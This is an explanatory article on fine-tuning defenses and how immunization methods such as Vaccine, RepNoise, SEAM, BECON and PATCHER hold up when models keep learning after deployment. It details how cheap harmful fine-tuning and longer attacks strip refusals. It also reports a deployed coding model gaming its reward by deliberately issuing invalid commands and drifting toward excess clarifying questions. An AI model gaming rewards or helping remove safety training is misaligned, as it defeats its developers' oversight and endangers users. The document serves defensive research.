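# Fine-tuning defenses for AI models that keep learning

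## One-off fine-tuning and models that keep learning

Fine-tuning defenses are methods for preserving a language model's safety behavior when someone trains the model further. Interest in them grew after 2023, when experiments showed that a short, very cheap training run could undo much of a developer's work to make a model refuse harmful requests. Most of the methods assume a single training run with a start and an end. Some AI systems no longer fit that assumption because their developers keep updating them while people use them, and researchers are working on others that would update themselves.

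### What further training changes

A language model produces text by passing its input through large tables of numbers, its weights. Its knowledge sits in those numbers, and so does its habit of declining certain requests. Training changes them a little at a time. In one gradient step, the training program runs the model on a few examples, expresses the errors as a single number (the loss), works out for each weight which direction would bring the loss down, and moves the weight a small distance that way:

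θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss, and the learning rate η scales the size of each step. The rule has no term that preserves what the model already does well, so training will change a weight to make answers about tax law more accurate even if the change makes refusals slightly less reliable.

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it general ability. Later, safety training makes it refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules, either by having it imitate good responses or by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training on chosen examples, usually to make the model better at one job. Each example consists of a system prompt s, a user's message u and a wanted answer a. Fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ to the model's weights θ that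 makes the wanted answers most probable, by minimizing the sum of −log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ) over the examples. This objective does not include safety unless someone adds it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It leaves the original tables of weights unchanged and, for each table, trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to it. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, two matrices of width 8 hold about 65,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. LoRA can still undo safety training, because the model's answers depend on the sum of the original weights and the trained addition. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used LoRA for the demonstrations in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, and the model's harmful answers rose steeply as they put more harmful examples into the training data.

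### The 2023 result

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) prompted much of this work with their experiments in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models that were then current, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, and gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of responses that scored 5. This rate is one version of the field's usual measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. A lower ASR is safer, and researchers use the term even for experiments that involve no attack.

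Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama-2 took five gradient steps and raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%.

Providers can look for harmful fine-tuning data, but harmless data can also make a model less safe, and that is harder to guard against. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar collection, raised the rate somewhat less for both models. A set of questions about images, which they could test only on Llama-2, raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%.

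Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but how much depends heavily on the data and the settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches mostly made the damage worse, while extra passes over Alpaca did not reliably add to it. Huang and colleagues saw hardly any change in harmfulness when they trained only on movie-review sentiment, though they had picked a low learning rate partly because it kept harmfulness from changing much. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) found that ASR rose on two other models after harmless training on math, on code and on the same movie-review data. The exact percentages come from models that are now several generations old.

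Qi and colleagues offered two explanations and did not decide between them. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, so that training a model to comply with requests also trains it not to refuse. The first explanation suggests adding refusal examples to the training data. Mixing 250 of them into the Alpaca run on GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered the harmfulness rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 gave no further improvement (22.1%). Both rates were still well above the 5.5% measured before training.

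### The job that most defenses assume

The standard setting is a commercial service. A provider safety-trains a pre-trained model, a customer uploads a dataset, and the provider runs one fine-tuning job on it. The customer then uses the resulting model through the provider's servers. Before making the model available, the provider can test it on harmful requests and withhold it if it fails. Qi and colleagues recommend such a test, but they also show that a customer can plant a trigger phrase that it will miss.

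Huang and colleagues describe a setting in which the customer chooses only the data. The provider chooses the training method and its settings, may filter the data, and holds its own set of safety examples. A customer may upload harmful examples on purpose, but Huang and colleagues consider it more common for a customer to have collected them without noticing.

According to the paper, repeating the safety training after every fine-tuning job costs too much to do for each customer and may undo some of the fine-tuning the customer paid for.

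That leaves three points at which a defense can act, a grouping that *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defenses, shares with most of the literature:

- Before fine-tuning, the provider can immunize the model, which means giving it extra training before release so that later fine-tuning cannot easily remove its safety behavior (researchers have written down formal conditions for success).
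- During fine-tuning, the provider can constrain the update, for instance by mixing in safety examples, freezing some layers or blocking changes in directions that affect refusals.
- After fine-tuning, the provider can look for damage and repair it without retraining the whole model.

*Antibody* (2026), which itself proposes a defense, points out that immunization is economically attractive because the provider pays for it once, before any fine-tuning. This saving depends on every customer's job starting from the same safe model. A thousand customers produce a thousand different models, but each is one training run away from the original, and no customer inherits another's damage.

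### Models whose weights go on changing

A self-updating model is one whose weights keep changing after release, no matter who or what makes the updates. A model can become self-updating in several ways, which can overlap.

Continual learning means training a single model on a succession of tasks or data while trying to keep what it learned before. Test-time training means updating the model's weights on the current input before it answers. For example, a model might train on a long document before answering questions about it. In self-modification, the model or an AI agent working on it decides how to change the model, whether by picking the training data, altering the training procedure, or writing new values directly into the weights.

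The memory features of ordinary chatbots don't change the model's weights. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking up a stored note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that anyone can delete a bad note, but there is no reliable way to remove a bad pattern from the weights.

Frequent weight updates are already in commercial use, most clearly in Composer, the coding model from the AI code editor company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version, and releases it if nothing has got noticeably worse. In a comparison on live users, Composer's code edits were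 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The post gives no figures for refusals.

The Oxford essay, from January 2026, would probably classify this as very frequent releases rather than continual learning, since people interact with a fixed version that Cursor has tested. With several versions a day, though, the distinction is becoming less clear.

Composer is unusual, though. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a Gradient Flow newsletter issue from around late summer 2026, counts more than 20 startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business, but finds that most of what is arriving now consists of stored memories and revised instructions, and that ongoing weight updates are a harder step. Frontier researchers still describe the general problem as unsolved. On a September podcast, *AI researchers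 debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says that if superintelligence has not arrived by 2036, the most likely technical explanation includes a failure to solve continual learning. Researchers continue to propose approaches, such as *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026), which would offer continual learning as a service for AI agents already in use.

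Test-time training looks further from everyday products. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, describes two Google designs. In the first, Titans, a small memory module rewrites its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google had built the second, a successor called HOPE, at 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny compared with commercial models.

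Self-modification is also at the research stage, and the work is very recent. In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that an open model with 27 billion parameters had edited its own weights without a training run and become 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. The same month, doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) described an AI agent that changes a network's data, objective, update rule or architecture during training. Fan and colleagues contrast their result with what they describe as normal practice, in which a model is trained once and then frozen. Most models in use at the end of 2026 are still treated this way.

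### What changes when training does not stop

When customers fine-tune a model through a service, any of them might be an attacker, and much defensive effort goes into catching harmful data. But a model that keeps learning from its users can lose its refusals even if nobody means any harm, because it gets better at satisfying them. The Oxford essay imagines a coding assistant whose users sometimes object to a refusal, usually for good reasons. Updates that reward user satisfaction then teach it to give in when users object. The same mechanism affected a real model, Cursor's Composer, though not in its safety behavior. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by deliberately issuing one when it was likely to fail. No user had attacked it, and a filter for harmful text would not have caught the problem.

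A model that keeps learning also has no final version. With one-off fine-tuning, a test of the finished model describes what customers will get, and a repair made afterwards lasts. When another update is always coming, it can make the test results out of date and undo the repair, so the provider loses what some researchers call the last-mover advantage. Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a set of slides from February 2026, argues that current safety evaluations are too expensive to run continually. That seems right for weeks of expert probing but too pessimistic for automated tests, which Cursor runs on every version. It is unclear how much those tests can catch in a five-hour cycle.

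When a model keeps learning, each update starts from the model the previous one produced, so changes can accumulate. If one update raised ASR by half a percentage point, a test of 330 requests would show fewer than two extra failures, which a provider could easily dismiss as noise. At one update every five hours, the model would go through a hundred updates in three weeks, and if the increases simply added up, ASR would rise by 50 points. They might not, because some updates could cancel others, and the extra passes over Alpaca suggest that more training does not always do more damage. Testing a single job cannot show whether the increases add up.

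Because changes accumulate, the version a defense measures from also matters. Drift is the change in a model's behavior or weights since a stated earlier version. Many defenses compare each update with an earlier version, called the reference model, and pull the update back towards it. A frozen reference stays the same, while a rolling reference is replaced by the newest version after each update. With a rolling reference, a rule that limits each update to a distance ε allows a total distance of up to tε after t updates, so the model can end up far from any version that anyone tested even if every update obeys the rule.

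The last difficulty is keeping the model able to learn. This is part of a general problem called the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which whatever protects old behavior tends to get in the way of new learning. If a customer's model needs to learn only one task, nobody may notice that a defense has left it slightly less able to learn afterwards, but a self-updating model has to learn the hundredth task as well as the first. Freezing the model would preserve its refusals but stop it from learning at all. In the slides, Chan credits LoRA, replay (mixing stored earlier examples into new training) and model size with making forgetting less of a problem, but classes LoRA adapters among the solutions that work for a single step and do not build up.

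Defenders have more control over a self-updating model than over a downloadable open model, because the provider usually runs the updates on its own machines with its own code. Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it however they like, so the developer can only intervene before release. The provider of a self-updating model can apply a rule to every update, refuse any update that breaks it, and keep old versions to return to. It doesn't have to rely on a protection added months earlier surviving every later update. This advantage shrinks if the model chooses or writes the updates, and disappears if the weights leave the provider's control.

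### Two ways to fail

ASR alone is a poor guide to whether a defense works, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. A defense can also fail through over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Alssum and colleagues define safety as both refusing harmful prompts and complying with safe ones.

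Many studies report ASR alongside accuracy on the customer's task. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a harmfulness score with fine-tuning accuracy. This pairing shows when a defense blocks learning, but it can miss over-refusal altogether, since a test of arithmetic or movie reviews contains few questions that look dangerous. ASR figures from different studies are also not directly comparable when the test requests and graders differ. Qi and colleagues, for example, count only responses with the worst possible grade.

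Over repeated updates, a model can gradually come to refuse too much, just as it can gradually stop refusing when it should. If a provider adds safety training to every update, each one also trains the model to refuse, and a small excess of caution could grow. Something similar happened to Cursor's Composer model, though not with dangerous requests. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it did not write, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Without a fix, the rate of edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often the model edited code, and it changed the reward.

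## Immunization and the training budget it assumes

Immunization happens before release, so its designers have to guess how much training the model will go through afterwards. Some specify a number of training steps, while for others the guess is just the length of the attack they happened to test. A good guess can be enough for a customer's single fine-tuning job, but a self-updating model has no last step, so it will eventually train for longer than any number the designers choose.

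### What an immunized model has to do

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions for successful immunization. They assume an attacker who has the model's weights and a dataset, D_harm, of harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attacker trains on D_harm up to a budget of T steps, and lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch. Let M[t] be an ordinary safety-trained model after t steps of further training, and M*[t] an immunized one. A function f scores how harmful the model's answers are, for example with a toxicity classifier, and the defender chooses φ, the highest acceptable score.

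Resistance comes in two strengths. Under strong resistance the score never passes φ, no matter how long the attacker trains:

f(M*[t], D_harm) ≤ φ for every t

Under weak resistance the score may pass φ eventually, and the defender tries to put that moment off. What counts is the longest stretch of training that the model survives:

t_max = the largest t such that f(M*[s], D_harm) ≤ φ for all s ≤ t

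If t_max is larger than T, the attacker runs out of money first.

Stability means that immunization has not made the model worse at ordinary work before anyone attacks it. With g as a measure of ability and D_ref as a set of harmless tests:

g(M*[0], D_ref) ≈ g(M[0], D_ref)

A defense must generalize because the defender will not have the attacker's data. A defense built with D_harm must also resist training on D′_harm, a set that shares no examples with it. This is easier when both sets contain the same kind of harm than when they differ, as when a defender who trained against toxic text faces an attacker who fine-tunes on harmful questions and answers.

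Trainability means that the immunized model can still learn a harmless task, D_ok, about as quickly as an ordinary model can:

g(M*[t₁], D_ok) ≈ g(M[t₂], D_ok), with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

Rosati and colleagues call trainability optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They still want it, because people with harmless purposes would otherwise have a reason to remove the defense. Trainability is essential for a self-updating model, which would otherwise be frozen.

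Strong resistance would solve the problem, but it is hard to achieve. Rosati and colleagues suggest cryptographic locks that stop anyone from changing the weights without authorization. These could work for a downloadable model, but they would not prevent drift in a self-updating model, because the provider authorizes every update.

In practice, the field works on weak resistance, which holds only for a limited number of training steps. For example, if a hypothetical defense withstands 1,000 steps and the model takes 50 a day, the model reaches the limit at the end of day 20. Its refusals won't necessarily collapse on day 21, but from then on nobody has evidence that the defense still works, even though the model has only kept learning as its provider intended.

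This calculation assumes that an ordinary step uses up as much of the budget as an attacker's step, which is probably too pessimistic. If an ordinary step used a hundredth as much, the same defense would last 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. The defense's lifetime depends heavily on this ratio, which a test that uses only harmful data cannot measure.

Weak resistance also can't deter drift the way it deters attackers, who pay for their training steps and can decide that the result isn't worth the price. Nobody makes that decision about drift, because the provider pays for each update to make the model better at its job, and the damage to refusals is a side effect.

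Rosati and colleagues' framework covers supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses to update Composer, and direct editing of the weights, which the 27-billion-parameter model in Fan and colleagues' experiment used to change itself.

### Four stand-ins for the attacker

A defender cannot train against every way a model might later be trained, so each method trains against a stand-in. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) reviews fifteen methods, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and finds that their training objectives reduce to four templates. Most of the methods try to keep the model from learning harmful behavior, which the paper calls anchoring. A few let the model learn it but make its general ability collapse at the same time, which the paper calls self-destruction.

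Every template starts from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align = L_s + L_c. The safety term L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the capability term L_c is low when it answers harmless ones well. The harmful loss L_h is low when the model readily produces harmful answers, so an attacker tries to reduce L_h.

In the simplest template, the stand-in is a small disturbance δ, chosen from a limited set Δ to do as much damage as possible:

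[max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ)] + λ L_c(θ)

Training on this loss moves the model into a basin, a region of weight space where small changes to the weights leave its refusals intact. Vaccine is the best-known example. Harmful fine-tuning damages refusals by shifting the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between layers. Vaccine therefore disturbs the activations at every layer while training the model to keep refusing. Here and in the other templates, λ sets the weight of a term. The extent of the protection depends on the size of Δ.

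RepNoise goes after the material that an attacker would build on. Its template is

L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h)

where D_h is the defender's own set of harmful examples. The minus sign makes training push the harmful loss up, and R_purge penalizes useful structure in the activations that harmful inputs produce. RepNoise pushes those activations towards random noise, layer by layer, so that the harmful gradient has little to work with. This removes the structure that exists when the defender does the training. Nothing prevents later training from building more.

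Another template includes a rehearsal of the attack itself:

L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, evaluates the resulting weights θ′, and penalizes the original weights if the copy has turned out badly. Booster simulates a single step and penalizes the drop in harmful loss that the step achieves. For a small step, this amounts to penalizing the length of the harmful gradient. TAR simulates K steps of fine-tuning, drawn from a range of attacks, where K is the assumed training budget. At points during those steps, it rewards the model for still preferring refusals or, in another version, for making predictions so spread out that they are useless to the attacker.

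The last template contains no rehearsal. It adds a trap that ties harmful learning to the loss of other abilities, using harmful data D_h and harmless data D_c:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents the clearest version, SEAM. It computes the model's gradients on harmful and harmless examples, and trains the model to minimize the cosine of the angle between them. At a cosine of −1 the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a step that improves the model's harmful answers makes its harmless ones worse. SEAM also raises the loss on harmful examples in advance, so an attacker needs more steps to make the model harmful and does more damage to its general abilities in the process. In tests on Llama-2, an attacker used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps. The model stayed safe at low learning rates, while at the highest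 rate its average score on general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing on some of them.

SDD uses a cruder trap, training the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. To get relevant answers, an attacker has to undo that training, which should damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

Zloczower and colleagues point out that all four stand-ins are finite. A defense covers disturbances up to a certain size, the activations the model had when the defense was applied, a rehearsal of a certain length, or a link between gradients that earlier training created. After release, nothing keeps the model within those conditions.

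### Training past the budget

Zloczower and colleagues tested defenses outside those conditions with a very simple but prolonged attack. They applied six defenses to each of four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). Three were of the basin type: Vaccine, VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples that the model handles worst, and an unlearning method. Booster and CTRAP both rehearse an attack, and CTRAP trains the rehearsed copy to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. The sixth defense was SDD.

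They then fine-tuned every defended model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful request-and-answer pairs, or 3,375 steps of eight examples each. A model taking 50 steps a day would need a little over two months to take that many. They repeated each run at three learning rates and trained undefended copies the same way. They tested 21 checkpoints per run on 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data, and an automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to someone with the harmful aim.

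Across six defenses, four models and three learning rates, all 72 defended runs ended with a model more harmful than it was at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. Most of the defenses did not delay the rise much, since it usually came within the first pass over the data, about when it came in the undefended model. Immunization hardly mattered for Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate. After three passes, the six defended models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528.

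VAA held on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defended model started with a general ability score of 0.425, against 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr, so it had lost more than a third of its measured ability before the attack began. That fails the stability condition badly. On Qwen3, the same defense let harmfulness climb to 0.363 and then fall back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, making the model less useful to attackers and ordinary users alike. By contrast, with Vaccine on Llama-2 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability improved from 0.451 to 0.537.

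Zloczower and colleagues used a single random seed for each run, so small differences between defenses mean little, but a rise in all 72 runs is unlikely to be luck. The attack repeats the same 9,000 examples, so it tests longer training but not more varied training. The ability score comes from only 600 questions, which the researchers had also used to choose the settings for four of the defenses. The tests also have their own training budget of 3,375 steps, and VAA on Zephyr might fail at 10,000.

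The experiment also covers only three of the four templates. It includes no method that removes harmful information, and it omits RepNoise, TAR and SEAM. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the random seed or the training program was enough to overturn published conclusions about RepNoise and TAR. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) have since tested both methods and their own, BECON, against longer attacks on Llama-2. They trained each model on harmful data alone and measured the percentage of its answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model flagged as harmful.

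| Passes over the harmful data | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

RepNoise is an example of weak resistance. It held steady for twenty passes, and anyone who stopped testing there might have thought the resistance was permanent. By a hundred passes, the three methods were within about three points of each other.

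### Buying a bigger budget

If the rehearsed attack is too short, the obvious reply is to rehearse a longer one. TAR makes this expensive because it simulates a new attack for every defensive step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, a paper from June 2026, introduces a cheaper method called PATCHER. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then spends 1,000 steps training the original model to refuse harmful requests both as it is and with δ added:

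α L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) L(θ), with α = 0.5

Here L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. After the 1,000 steps, PATCHER computes a new δ, and it runs this loop fifteen times.

The test attack fine-tuned all the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 math problems. That is almost seven times as long as the attack PATCHER rehearsed. On the AdvBench set of harmful requests, PATCHER ended with an ASR of 18.2%, against 56.0% for ordinary safety training. The older immunization methods did no better than ordinary safety training, with 57.4% for Booster, 72.6% for Vaccine and 91.2% for TAR. PATCHER's result is encouraging, although the model still complied with nearly one in five harmful requests.

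PATCHER's protection also depended on the attacker's data. When the attacker used a different harmful dataset, Toxic-DPO, the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench was 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for ordinary safety training, although the gap was wider on two other sets of requests. Protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. Lengthening the rehearsal from 50 to 300 steps helped a lot, but further steps helped less and less.

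The mathematics behind PATCHER gives one reason to doubt that longer rehearsals can keep up with training that never stops. While building the defense, the training program follows a gradient that approximates the ideal one, meaning the gradient that would best preserve safety after an attack of T_test steps. For small learning rates, the relative error σ of this approximation satisfies

σ ≤ η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)] + terms of order η²

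T_train is the length of the rehearsal, M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. The second term in the brackets shrinks as the rehearsal gets longer and disappears when the rehearsal is as long as the attack. The first term grows with T_test whatever the defender does. The true error could be much smaller than this upper bound, but improvement is guaranteed only while σ stays below 1, so the guarantee eventually fails for a model that trains indefinitely.

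A provider that runs its own updates could immunize the model again whenever the budget runs out, but this would take a lot of training. Fifteen loops of 1,300 steps add up to 19,500 steps of defensive training, and the method was tested against 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. At 50 steps a day, a provider that started over every 40 days would take almost ten times as many steps on defense as on learning. Topping up an existing defense might take far less training than building it from nothing, and PATCHER's reported running time, 2.25 times that of ordinary safety training, is tolerable if immunization happens only once. But repeating it in any form gives up the method's whole appeal, which was that it only had to be done once.

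Nguyen and colleagues' reply, from November 2026, is to change the shape of the loss around the released model so that harmful training makes slow progress. Earlier work had tried this with the condition number κ, the steepest curvature of the harmful loss divided by the flattest. A large κ means something like a long valley with steep walls and an almost level floor, where gradient descent has to take tiny steps to avoid bouncing off the walls. For well-behaved losses and a suitable step size, the distance to the attacker's ideal weights θ* satisfies

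‖θ_t − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²

With κ = 1,000, the right-hand side takes about 693 steps to halve. But this only limits how slow the attack can be. A real attack may be much faster, especially if the harmful loss is steep where the model starts.

BECON therefore also flattens the harmful loss around the model's current weights. It takes a trial step of length ρ down the harmful gradient and penalizes the resulting drop in loss, L_h(θ) − L_h(θ_trial), which for small ρ is about ρ‖∇L_h(θ)‖. Booster does something similar, but BECON gives more weight to the harmful examples that react most strongly and adds the curvature term. Flattening accounts for most of the reduction in harmful answers. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on 1,000 math examples, with 20% replaced by harmful ones, 23.9% of answers were harmful without immunization, 20.1% with the curvature term alone, 10.4% with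 flattening alone, and 3.7% with both.

Under harmful-only training, the plateau eventually ends, as the table shows. A higher learning rate also gets the attacker past it. At five passes, raising the rate tenfold from 10⁻⁵ increased the harmful share from 1.0% to 47.9%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and that larger attack budgets remain a problem for future work. BECON also lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 76.3% to 71.7%, and the immunized model learned math slightly less well.

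A defender can misjudge more than the attacker's training budget. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (Sarker, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the common complaint that real fine-tuning runs for thousands of updates and wears out defenses built for a few. Its method, CLAMP, tries to make harmful training contractive, which roughly means that successive steps settle near a point instead of carrying the weights away. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLAMP and three other methods, mostly on image models, while varying the attacker's data, learning rate and starting weights. Protection often shrank to almost nothing, and using the attacker's new learning rate when building the defense did not restore it.

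A provider that runs its own updates is better placed than the defenders in Li and colleagues' tests because it knows its own learning rate, though it does not know what its users will ask next year.

### Ordinary learning follows other gradients

All 72 of Zloczower and colleagues' defended runs trained the model only on harmful answers, so they are weak evidence about a model that is learning tax law. Although the measurement does not carry over to ordinary drift, the argument still applies that a defense covers limited conditions and nothing keeps the model within them.

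Some simple mathematics suggests where the argument is strong and where it isn't, though what follows is inference and no experiment described here tests it. Suppose the model takes a step on ordinary data with loss L_u. To a first approximation the harmful loss changes by

−η ∇L_h(θ) · ∇L_u(θ)

The model becomes more harmful when the two gradients point in similar directions. If a defense has made ∇L_h very small, as Booster and BECON try to do, then the product is small whichever way the ordinary gradient points. So a plateau should protect the model during harmless training as well as harmful training, as long as the model stays on it.

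How long ordinary training would take to leave the plateau depends on the direction in which it moves the weights, which would have to be measured. A plateau slows an attacker because the attacker's gradient is small there, so each step moves the weights only a little. Ordinary training has gradients of normal size, as the trainability condition more or less requires, so it could reach the edge in fewer steps than an attacker would need. But nothing steers it towards the edge, so it could also stay on the plateau for years.

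Even the attacker may train faster than the theory implies. Nguyen and colleagues' proofs assume plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Most people, including Nguyen and colleagues in their own experiments, use optimizers that rescale each weight's steps according to the recent size of its gradient, which cancels some of the benefit of making gradients small. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in image classifiers protected by a large condition number. On one dataset, the defense reduced the attacker's accuracy by 35.6%, but by only 10.1% when the attacker switched to such an optimizer.

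A few short tests used harmless data, but most of them give little evidence that the defenses work, because the training did no damage to the undefended model either. After training on 1,000 clean math problems, 1.9% of the BECON model's answers and 1.4% of the Booster model's were harmful, compared with only 2.1% for a model with ordinary safety training. Wang and colleagues trained on Alpaca alone and measured harmfulness by averaging a classifier's ratings of the answers. The score stayed at 5.0% in the undefended model and rose from 3.8% to 4.0% in the SEAM model.

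In a more informative test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models for three passes on 2,000 requests that look sensitive but are harmless, paired with helpful answers. This is quite close to what a self-updating model might learn from users who object to refusals. In a separate test on unsafe prompts, the undefended model's refusal rate fell from 100% to 90% after this fine-tuning, while SEAM's fell from 100% to 98%. Both models also refused fewer safe prompts, with the rate falling from 24% to 14% in the undefended model and from 16% to 8% in SEAM. So immunization against harmful data can also reduce the damage from harmless data, at least in one short run. SEAM's two-point loss could still grow over fifty such runs. None of these tests involved a sequence of updates, although researchers have tested at least one defense, Vaccine, on a succession of domains.

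### Could harmless learning set off a trap?

Unlike anchoring, self-destruction could be set off by the provider's own training. A provider that trains its model every day therefore needs to be sure that the model breaks only under harmful training.

If SEAM makes harmful and harmless gradients point in opposite directions, a training step that improves harmless answers also makes harmful ones less likely. Ordinary learning would then move the model away from self-destruction. Wang and colleagues' limited results are consistent with this. The SEAM model learned movie-review sentiment and news classification about as well as an undefended model, and math slightly less well. Its general ability rose from 50.8% to 52.4% after the sensitive-but-harmless training. When they mixed 20% harmful data into Alpaca, its ability stayed at 50.8% and its average harmfulness score reached only 9.5%, against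 76.6% for the undefended model. A few harmful examples in the training stream probably won't destroy the model's abilities.

These runs were mild, however. A model protected by SEAM collapses when the attack is intense, and Wang and colleagues count LoRA among the weaker attacks, which the model resists without collapsing. The run on sensitive requests used LoRA. Cursor, by contrast, adjusts all of Composer's weights several times a day.

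The rest is inference. SEAM trains a model so that two particular gradients oppose each other, one from a collection of harmful questions and one from Alpaca. Plenty of useful data resembles neither. A model that learns from toxicologists or security engineers will train on answers that share vocabulary and content with harmful ones, and the resulting gradient might point slightly in the harmful direction. Each step would then slightly reduce the model's general ability, and the losses could add up over thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues showed that a trap built from seven categories of harm also caught attacks that used seven others. This is good for security, but it also means that the trap reacts to data it wasn't built from, and nobody knows exactly which other data will trigger it.

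They also plotted gradients from one part of the undefended model and found harmful and harmless ones mixed together, which they think partly explains why harmless fine-tuning damages refusals. The overlap is only partial, because the plot leaves out the direction of greatest variation, along which the two kinds differ clearly. Still, it suggests that harmless gradients don't naturally have a distinct direction in weight space, so SEAM has to create the separation.

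A gradual loss of protection seems more likely than sudden collapse. The immunization took 500 steps of deliberate training, and ordinary updates do nothing to maintain it. The angle between the gradients depends on the current weights, so it may drift back towards its original value. The model would then lose its protection without any drop in ability that could alert the provider.

SDD has its own problem if the model learns from its users. A model trained with SDD answers harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. If it also does this for requests that only look harmful, people with legitimate questions will get useless answers and complain. Updates that reward user satisfaction would then train the model to give relevant answers, which is the change SDD is meant to penalize.

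A provider could monitor some of this with fairly little compute. Every few hundred steps, it could run a general ability test and recompute the cosine between the harmful and harmless gradients, taking the harmless gradient first on Alpaca and then on a sample of its own recent training data. If the cosine on Alpaca rose from −1 towards zero, the trap would be wearing off. A positive cosine on the provider's own data would mean that everyday learning has started to push the model towards harmful answers.

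## Single-task defenses carried through a sequence of updates

If a defense allows a small loss of safety in each training job, only testing it over a sequence of jobs can show whether the losses add up. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested defenses designed for one job on several in a row.

### Five subjects in a row

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, and in a longer version of the experiment continued with finance and science. Each subject had 5,000 training examples, none chosen to be harmful. The model went through each set three times in batches of 16, or about 940 steps per subject and 4,700 for all five. At 50 steps a day, all five would take about three months. They used LoRA throughout and repeated the training with five random seeds.

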